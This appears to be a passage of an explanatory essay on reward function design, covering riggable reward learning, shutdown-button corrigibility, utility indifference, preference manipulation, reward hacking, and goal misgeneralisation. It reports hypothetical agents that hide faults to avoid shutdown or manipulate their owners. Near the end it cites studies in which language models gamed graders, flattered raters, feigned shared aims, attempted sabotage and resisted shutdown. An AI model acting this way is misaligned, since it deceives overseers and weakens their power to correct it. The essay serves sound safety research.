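They compare this to instructions in an envelope. If an agent has to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope during the next hour, it can write the note itself. If it has to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, forging a note gains it nothing. For the courier, the default could be to ask without mentioning the customer. By the courier's own score, paying for the answer "speed" would then be worth 4 and asking plainly 8.

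They tested the idea in a small grid world based on the child's choice. Money lies one step north of the agent and is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east, and each move costs 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody gives each goal a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's default is to walk to the mother, so its reward is whatever she would say. The researchers treated that reward as the correct one and trained each agent 1,000 times:

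| What the agent expects | Standard agent | Its true return | Counterfactual agent | Its true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
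| Both agree, on an unknown career | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks over to ask a question whose answer it already knows, because only a real answer changes its reward. In the second, it avoids asking because an answer would lower its own score from 4.9 to less than 1. The counterfactual agent's advantage in the third row is partly a matter of definition, since asking the father would have been right if the researchers had counted his answer as correct.

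To use this remedy, the designer has to choose a default policy, give the agent a way to work out where that policy would have led, and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. She has to do this in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

The courier's owner also gives up direct control, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. If she changes her mind at noon, her new order matters only as evidence of what she would have said under the default policy, and it may not be useful evidence of that.

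### Compensation for a change of reward

An alternative is to let the owner change the reward at any time and compensate the agent for the change. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study the simplest case, a button that tells an agent to shut down. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it and does not try to manipulate or deceive them. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent receives its ordinary reward unless they press the button, in which case it receives an amount c for shutting down and less for anything else.

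Suppose that the courier's ordinary work is worth 10 and its owner presses the button half the time. The courier can lower that chance to 10% by hiding a fault or raise it to 90% by driving badly, but either trick reduces its ordinary reward by 1. If it does neither, it expects 5 + 0.5c. Hiding the fault gives it 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is better if c is below 7.75. Driving badly gives it 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is better if c is above 10.25. If the tricks didn't reduce its ordinary reward, the courier would have a reason to use one of them unless c were exactly 10, the value of its ordinary work.

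Soares and colleagues give a general proof that an agent will have an incentive to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if the reward for shutting down is low enough, and to cause the press if the reward is high enough. They warn that if the reward is too high, an agent might deliberately do harm so that its programmers shut it down. They also consider penalties for deception but find them unsatisfactory, because the agent would still have a reason to search for deceptive acts that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

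Utility indifference extends the choice of c = 10 to a switch between any two rewards. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, an agent that changes from reward R to reward R′ receives a single extra payment at the switch:

$$C=V^*(R)-V(R')$$

V\*(R) is the most that the agent could still have earned under the old reward, and V(R′) is what it expects to earn under the new one. After a switch, its expected total is V(R′) + C = V\*(R), the same as if the switch had never happened. A courier that changes from speed to care receives 10 − 6 = 4. If the chance of a switch is p, its expected total is

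$$p\,(6+4)+(1-p)\times 10=10$$

so it gains nothing by raising or lowering p. Once the switch has happened, the payment is fixed, and the courier can add to its total only by taking care.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. Half of the guests are adults, and a guest's looks suggest the right age group two-thirds of the time. The robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband. People check the ID of 1% of guests, and the robot loses 1 if it made the wrong decision about that guest's wristband. If the robot adds up these rewards, it does best to give everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. A compensating reward when it moves from the door to the bar cancels the gain from extra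 drinks, so it hands out wristbands based on guests' looks but still serves anyone wearing one.

Because of the compensatory reward, the agent plans as though the switch will never happen, so it can waste work, like the courier that moves parcels on Friday to a depot it never uses. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that this arrangement is unstable, since an agent could delete the compensatory reward without changing its expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than V(R′). If the courier's designer subtracted 99% of it, the courier would expect a reward of 10.06 with a switch and 10 without one. This gives the courier a small incentive to keep the compensatory reward, but also to get its owner to press the button.

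The size of the payment also depends on when the designer measures the agent's prospects. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a payment equal to what an agent would expect to earn once it reaches a state where someone might press the button. If some other path has better prospects, the agent still has a reason to avoid the button, or to turn itself into an agent without one. A payment equal to what the agent would earn by avoiding shutdown removes that reason but creates exact ties between options, so the reward often no longer determines what the agent does.

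Even when indifference works, it does not make an agent helpful. The courier has no reason to repair a broken button that matters only during a shutdown, or to check that it has understood an order. Arbital's introductory article *Utility indifference* calls for an agent that tries to preserve the shutdown switch and will neither prevent nor cause its use. The agent in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) does have an incentive to protect its shutdown reward whenever someone might press the button. But it has the same incentive to protect the rest of its reward function, and it avoids building successors whose rewards would lead them to act differently. A designer who found a mistake in the reward could therefore shut the agent down, but could not count on its help to fix the mistake.

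### When the person's own preferences change

The courier's trick changes what its owner says but not what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers AI systems that change what people want. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to calm her worries about her health, since that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied, although at the start she would have been horrified by this outcome.

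Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It adds a variable θ to an ordinary MDP for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's action can change θ as well as the state of the world:

$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

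In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions are:

| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob wants the AI to behave in his preferred way even while he is in the other state. To say which policy is best, the designer has to decide whose judgement counts at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. If Bob starts in his natural state and the interaction lasts three steps, the results are:

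| Objective | Judgement that counts | Total for doing nothing | Total for always influencing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 | Influence |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | 30 | 300 | Influence |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start, applied to every step | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | The judgement Bob would have had at each step without the AI | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
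| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | 30 | Not allowed | Do nothing |
| Myopic | Bob's now, looking only one step ahead | 10 for the first step | −100 for the first step | Do nothing |
| Privileged | That of the version of Bob the designer considers correct | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Both versions, neither of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | 30 and −300 | Not allowed | Do nothing |

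Most of the objectives leave Bob alone in this example, but several fail in others. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the initial-reward objective keeps him one, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. The initial-reward, natural-shifts and myopic objectives all push Derek to become a poet because he wants to be one, although he will hate the life once he has it. The natural-shifts objective closely resembles the counterfactual remedy with inaction as the default, and it gives an AI no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

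ParetoUD and the constrained objective avoid these harms, but often by ruling out everything except inaction. Whether inaction is right depends on details that the model leaves out. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the AI to have nudged her. The payoffs and transitions are the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on the mathematics must treat the two cases alike, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to influencing Bob.

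Changing how far ahead the AI plans does not solve the problem either. Under real-time reward, influencing Bob becomes worthwhile only from the third step, so an AI that looked one or two steps ahead would not influence him. But clickbait raises satisfaction immediately and damages trust later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead mostly avoids it. For a simple class of problems in which influence is permanent, Carroll and colleagues prove that an AI that looks far enough ahead will choose influence if it leads to a higher average real-time reward in the long run than any policy without it.

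The numbers for Bob are invented, and the result under real-time reward depends on them. If natural Bob scored the influence at −1,000 instead of −100, it would take 13 steps instead of three to increase total reward. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers dispute. Initial and final reward avoid this comparison and give the same answers as before, but only because each ignores one version of Bob.

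A single fixed reward that depends on the whole history can express the designer's objective, but only once she has decided which version of Bob should count.

### Influence in trained systems

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already optimise objectives similar to some of these. A recommender system that adds up clicks comes close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Language-model training on human comparisons resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then earn more reward by flattering the raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information from them. Carroll and colleagues cite two documented behaviours that fit this account, clickbait and sycophancy (the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear).

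These examples are also consistent with a simpler explanation. A model may become sycophantic without changing anyone's preferences, because its raters already preferred agreement. The language models that learned to write too many lists were likewise exploiting errors already in their reward models. A language model cannot alter its reward model during a training run if developers keep the reward model fixed. It can affect the next reward model if people rate its answers and developers train the new reward model on those ratings.

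More recent evidence supports only part of the argument. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2026 a growing tendency in models to follow a grader, which would give a model a reason to influence the grader if it could. But the models in their experiments did not change the grader, so the results do not show a trained system influencing the standard it was scored by.

Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence suggests testing for it directly by comparing how people's preferences develop when they use a system with how they would have developed had the system done nothing. Researchers could approximate this by randomly assigning people to use either a model trained on their feedback or a version without that training. This would measure the effect of the training but not of the whole system, because both groups would still be using a language model.

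## What makes a reward function generalise to new situations

Suppose that the courier's owner moves it to another town. In the old town, every customer had a green front door and nobody else did, so a reward for leaving parcels at green doors worked perfectly. In the new town, doors come in every colour. Asking whether the reward generalises to the new town could mean asking any of three things:

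- whether the reward still ranks outcomes correctly
- whether a courier retrained on it there would behave well
- whether a courier that has already trained on it would behave well there without retraining

The green-door reward fails in all three ways because it rewards leaving parcels with strangers. But a reward can fail in one way and not in another. A reward for reaching the customer would still rank outcomes correctly, and retraining on it would probably work. Yet a courier trained on it in the old town might have learned to look for green doors. A reward can also misjudge some outcomes without causing harm, if they are so bad that a retrained courier would avoid them anyway. Retraining can fail even with a correct reward if that reward is poorly suited to the learner.

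### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning often finds many rewards that explain an expert's behaviour equally well. Suppose an expert courier starts at a depot where one street leads north to the customer and another leads south to an empty market. The courier goes north. A reward for reaching the customer would explain this, and so would a reward for turning north. Roadworks then swap where the two streets lead. A courier retrained on the reward for reaching the customer goes south, but one retrained on the reward for turning north ends up at the market.

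Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this ambiguity disappears. They assume that an expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, so it takes better actions more often but never rules any out. Let λ be the size of the bonus and T(s′|s, a) the probability that action a leads from state s to s′. For any list of numbers v(s), one per state, exactly one reward explains the expert's policy π:

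$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Observing one expert in one town therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. The terms containing v can change the best policy in a town where the same actions lead elsewhere, because they contain the old town's transition probabilities. This distinguishes them from potential-based shaping, which looks similar but never changes the best policy.

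A second expert with the same reward helps if it works in a different town or discounts the future differently. An expert who turned south after the roadworks, for example, would rule out the reward for turning north. With |S| states, two experts leave 2|S| unknown values, and each state and action gives one equation. No evidence of this kind can reveal a constant added to every reward, because it never changes what anyone does. The two experts settle everything else exactly when

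$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

where I is the identity matrix and each T holds one action's transition probabilities in one expert's town. The condition depends only on the towns and the discount factors, so a designer can check it before watching any experts. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was always 35, the number required. Two grid worlds that differed only in how often the agent slipped also met the condition.

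No number of experts is enough to identify the full reward function if part of the state, such as the weather, is unaffected by anyone's actions. An expert who loves sunshine can't make it sunny, so their behaviour never reveals this preference.

A reward doesn't have to be fully identified to be useful for retraining in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing experts in two environments is enough to train an optimal policy in a third exactly when observing another expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. If it would, some reward fits both experts but trains a suboptimal policy in the third environment. They tested this in a grid world where wind pushed the agent around. The reward was never fully identifiable, but after four experts had been observed under different wind patterns, observing more did not narrow it down further, and the recovered reward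 trained an optimal policy under new winds.

Prior knowledge about the reward can also replace experts. In a model of a firm's investments, two experts gave a rank of 552, but full identification needed 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment) made it exactly identifiable in the same setting.

These results apply to experts who act optimally apart from the bonus for variety. People make systematic mistakes, and if the learned reward encodes a mistake as a preference, an agent trained on it will repeat the mistake in new situations. The results also assume that the experts share one reward, which is a strong assumption for different people.

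### Proxies that never mislead

A designer who writes the reward herself might hope for a proxy that leaves out details but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected return on one can never lower it on the other. Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean:

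| True values of attic, bedroom and kitchen | Values in the proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone scores above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom score above the kitchen alone |

The last two rows show how a proxy can fail in a new environment. The same proxy is safe in one house but unsafe in another where the kitchen matters more.

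Even the safe rows are safe only if the robot has to choose a fixed set of rooms. Suppose that in the first row it may choose at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning only the attic, and only one day in ten, has a value of 0.1 on both. The proxy therefore ranks the second policy higher, although its true value is lower. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

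Looking only at policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help. In the first row, a robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen has the highest possible proxy return, 2, and a true return of 2. A robot that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic 99% of the time, has a proxy return of 1.99 and a true return of 2.99. Raising the proxy return by 0.01 can therefore lower the true return by 0.99.

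Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that behave differently, including the set of all deterministic policies. To prove this, one gradually changes the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. At that point the two policies tie, and the changed reward is an unhackable proxy because it turns a difference into a tie without reversing the order of any pair.

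Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before deployment. They also argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to people's broader values. They acknowledge that their definition is very strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable if some excellent policy scores badly on it, even if training would never find that policy. For example, a reward for washing dishes would not reflect the value of solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve it. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues with hand-made proxies, in which optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

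### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

If almost every proxy can mislead, the designer needs to know by how much. The numerical difference between the proxy and the intended reward is a poor measure of this. Multiplying every reward by 100 greatly changes the numbers without changing the behaviour, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour.

EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes such irrelevant differences before comparing. It replaces each reward R with

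$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently at random. Any potential-based shaping cancels out of this expression. If ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, their distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only in scale and shaping, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. EPIC draws the next state at random, regardless of how the environment works, so it gives weight to moves that cannot happen, such as a jump across town.

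Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the environment's actual transitions. One of their methods picks any policy π, works out the value V^π of each state under reward R, and replaces R with

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

which is how much better action a is than π's usual behaviour. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two rewards.

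The two rewards at the depot show why the environment matters. If π chooses between the streets at random, and we ignore discounting, the adjusted rewards for each turn are:

| Reward | Old town, north | Old town, south | After roadworks, north | After roadworks, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A point for reaching the customer | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A point for turning north | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

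The distance is zero in the old town and as large as possible after the roadworks. EPIC would give the same distance both times.

Skalse and colleagues report that a STARC distance sets both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, whichever policies an optimiser moves between. They find that EPIC sets neither limit by their definition of regret, although its inventors had proved a narrower bound for optimal policies. In their experiments, STARC distances also tracked worst-case regret more closely. But the guarantee covers only the environment used in the calculation, so a designer needs to know how the new town works to tell whether retraining will work there.

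### Low error and high regret

Developers more often test a learned reward on examples kept back from training. A low average error on these examples is a poor predictor of what happens when an agent optimises the reward, because the agent will seek out situations that were rare in the test data.

Suppose the courier's designer tests a learned reward on 1,000 trips. On 999 of them the courier used ordinary streets, and the learned reward was exactly right. On the remaining trip the courier took a canal towpath worth −2, but the learned reward was 8. The average error is 10/1,000, or 0.01. But if the best street route is worth 5, a courier retrained on this reward will take the towpath every time, with a regret of 7.

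More generally, let π̂ be the best policy under the learned reward and π\* the best under the true one. If Err(π) is how far the learned reward misjudges policy π's expected return, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\text{Err}(\pi^*)+\text{Err}(\hat\pi)$$

A reward function's errors matter when they affect the actions the agent will take or should take, so test data helps only to the extent that it covers both. In the example, the towpath made up a thousandth of the test trips but all of the trips after retraining, so its error mattered a thousand times more than it did in the test. A large error can also be harmless. Adding 100 to the reward for every trip would ruin the test result without changing the courier's choice.

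Another way to evaluate a learned reward is to train an agent on it and judge what the agent does. Skalse and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation, and that a bad result could come from either the reward or the training.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Even a perfect reward doesn't determine what an agent trained on it will do in new situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines goal misgeneralisation as acting optimally for the training objective U in every training situation, but acting optimally for a different objective Ũ in new situations while doing very badly on U. A courier that skilfully carries every parcel to the nearest green door in a new town has misgeneralised its goal, whereas one that gets lost there has simply failed to generalise.

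Suppose two reward functions, U and Ũ, have the same optimal policies in every training situation. A training method that might produce any optimal agent might then, provably, produce one that pursues Ũ. For example, an agent might be trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the agent might learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These behaviours differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, the result is worse, because the agent then earns the most reward by predicting the engineer's labels, including the mistakes.

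The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and it proves only that misgeneralisation is possible. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of the agents that fit the data than others, in ways that researchers only partly understand. The theorem does mean, however, that better feedback on the same examples cannot solve the problem. Something else has to distinguish the two goals, such as new examples, a bias built into the learning method, or an inspection of the agent's internal workings.

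### Training where the goals come apart

Even rare new examples can make a difference, but only if the training method gives them enough weight. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) imagine a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. Let α be the share of training mazes in which pursuing the proxy can lose more than C of the true return, and β the share of such mazes in deployment. In the remaining mazes, pursuing the proxy loses no true return.

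If returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most α on average in training. If training stops once the mouse's average return is within ε of the best possible, and α ≤ ε, it can stop with a mouse that still pursues the corner and could lose more than βC in deployment. For example, when only 1% of mazes tell the goals apart, a mouse that scores within 1% of the best average may have learned the wrong goal.

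The alternative is to minimise the worst regret over mazes θ:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in maze θ. The courier applied the same rule to candidate rewards, but here there is one reward and the environments vary. If the mouse can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in any mixture of mazes, however rare the informative ones were in training. If the mouse cannot see the whole maze, the bound is looser.

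Using regret instead of return matters because an adversary that looked for the maze with the lowest return could pick one where the mouse cannot reach the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from it. Such a maze has zero regret, since no policy could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training mazes mostly had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense, but test mazes had ten keys and three chests. The researchers varied the share of informative training mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and compared three ways of choosing mazes:

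- Domain randomisation draws mazes from a fixed distribution, which amounts to maximising expected return.
- Prioritised level replay keeps a collection of mazes with high estimated regret and trains on those.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small edits to the mazes to produce similar ones.

With domain randomisation, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of mazes were informative, while about 1% was enough in the dish world. Both regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner world at 1%. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of informative mazes tested.

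In practice, a developer has to estimate regret. The researchers used the highest return the mouse ever achieved in a maze, minus its current average return. This estimate failed in the key world, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. In mazes with few chests, the mouse seldom earned a high return by chance, so the estimate was too low and the program did not favour those mazes.

The theorem also assumes that training can include informative situations and that the reward is correct in them. The second assumption is hard to meet, because designers tend to get the reward wrong for unusual situations. If they do, training that searches for high-regret situations will find these and teach the agent to follow the incorrect reward.

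### Goals left over from earlier training

Many agents train on several rewards in turn, and the last reward alone does not determine what they will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some then trained on a second object, and some trained with irrelevant objects in the maze. The researchers tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

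The agents chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required this. For agents trained without irrelevant objects, a single fitted score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of pairs held back from the fitting. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features that an agent learned to value in the first stage kept their value after the second, even if the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features.

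Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model. It gives each object a value φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features, w is a list of ten adjustable numbers, and S records how easily the agent learns each feature and confuses it with others. Training on a goal raises its value to a target 1/τ, by changing w as little as possible:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

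Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, the agent never confuses them, the target is 4 and every value starts at zero. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring then starts with a value of 2 because it is red, so training on it adds 1 each to red and ring. The agent now values red at 3, cross at 2 and ring at 1. If offered a black cross and a black ring, it will tend to choose the cross, although it most recently trained to find a ring. If it had first trained on a black cross instead of the red cross, it would have learned to value ring at 2.

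The model used one set of 57 fitted parameters for all the agents and predicted their choices better than the alternatives tested, including one that ignored all but the last stage. Parameters fitted only to agents with one stage also predicted the behaviour of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order had a small effect. The study used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one training run for each sequence of goals, and the preference for shape over colour may be specific to that kind of network.

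### Keeping several goals and choosing later

A developer can look for several goals that fit the training data and choose among them, instead of predicting which one an agent will learn. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn (2022), does this for classifiers. It trains a network with several outputs that must all be right on the labelled examples but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled examples from the new situation. A few extra labels then show which output to keep. For the mouse, one output might reward reaching the cheese and another reaching the corner, and a single label from a maze where the cheese is not in the corner would show which to keep.

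Stuart Armstrong and colleagues have developed concept extrapolation, which applies a similar idea to rewards. The agent works out different ways to extend its reward to unfamiliar situations, then chooses among them by asking a person or acting cautiously. In 2023 they reported that such an agent solved CoinRun without any new reward information. CoinRun is a platform game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training but elsewhere in testing.

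These methods turn a hidden ambiguity into a question that someone can answer. If every answer ruled out half of the remaining goals, four answers would be enough to identify one goal among 16. However, the methods need examples from the new situation, and the intended goal has to be among those they find. A network trained to disagree can do so in many irrelevant ways, such as over the colour of the maze walls. Trinh and colleagues instead have the agent recognise when a situation is unfamiliar and accept a penalty to ask an expert what to do, which does not require a list of goals.

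### Narrow training in language models

Developers of language models also train in stages. Brown and Young point to recent studies in which further training on a narrow objective changed behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The effect disappeared when users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind it.

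Mia Taylor and colleagues used examples closer to reward hacking in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They fine-tuned models on over a thousand harmless cases of exploiting a grading rule, in tasks such as writing poems or simple functions. The models then exploited graders in new tasks, and GPT-4.1 also gave dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

Both studies trained models to imitate examples, so neither tested a reward directly. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested one in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments Anthropic had used, where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage. Further training on ordinary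 conversations made it behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent.

When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider bad behaviour. The reward was the same with and without this instruction, so the reward function alone cannot explain how the behaviour generalised. The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to discover, so the study shows that an exploitable reward can cause wider bad behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide such behaviour until some feature of the context triggers it.

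### How much depends on the reward function

Steven Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers neglect the reward function, the part of a reinforcement-learning agent that most influences what it becomes. A program like AlphaZero becomes superhuman at winning Othello if it earns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and superhuman at losing if the two numbers are swapped. Yet he says a 300-page reinforcement-learning textbook typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest covers how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers inspired by AI study how the brain learns from rewards much more than they study the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks largely determine what is rewarding.

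Byrnes expects AI developers to return to agents that learn mainly from rewards, and believes that the wrong reward would make a powerful one indifferent to whether people live or die. He gives the example of a penalty for lying, which the program can apply only when it detects a lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught. He wants researchers to study how human drives sometimes produce compassion and respect for norms, and whether a program could have a similar reward.

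Part of his proposed answer is that the reward itself should generalise. Someone who sees a large spider and then closes her eyes still feels uneasy, because her brain penalises the belief that a spider is near as well as the sight of one. A penalty that depended only on sight would teach her to close her eyes. Similarly, a person can feel bad about a friend's suffering without seeing it. A reward that responded to an agent's beliefs might penalise undetected lies, but its designer would have to reliably identify those beliefs inside the agent.

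Some replies to the essay give the reward function a smaller role. Byrnes had contrasted people, who learn to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. One commenter answers that people start with abilities shaped by evolution and years of everyday experience, and learn on roads redesigned for human drivers over more than a century. On this view, pretraining and the environment explain most of the difference in learning speed. Another commenter thinks pretraining gives a language model a range of possible behaviours and reinforcement learning selects among them. That makes the reward important for language models too, and this commenter sees no established field of reward design there either.

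The point about driving convincingly explains how quickly people learn, but Byrnes is mainly concerned with what an agent ends up wanting. His Othello example works so well on that question because every game distinguishes winning from losing. In the maze experiments, the mouse was always rewarded for reaching the cheese, but whether it learned to pursue cheese or corners depended on its training mazes. A field of reward function design would therefore have to study rewards together with the situations in which agents learn from them.
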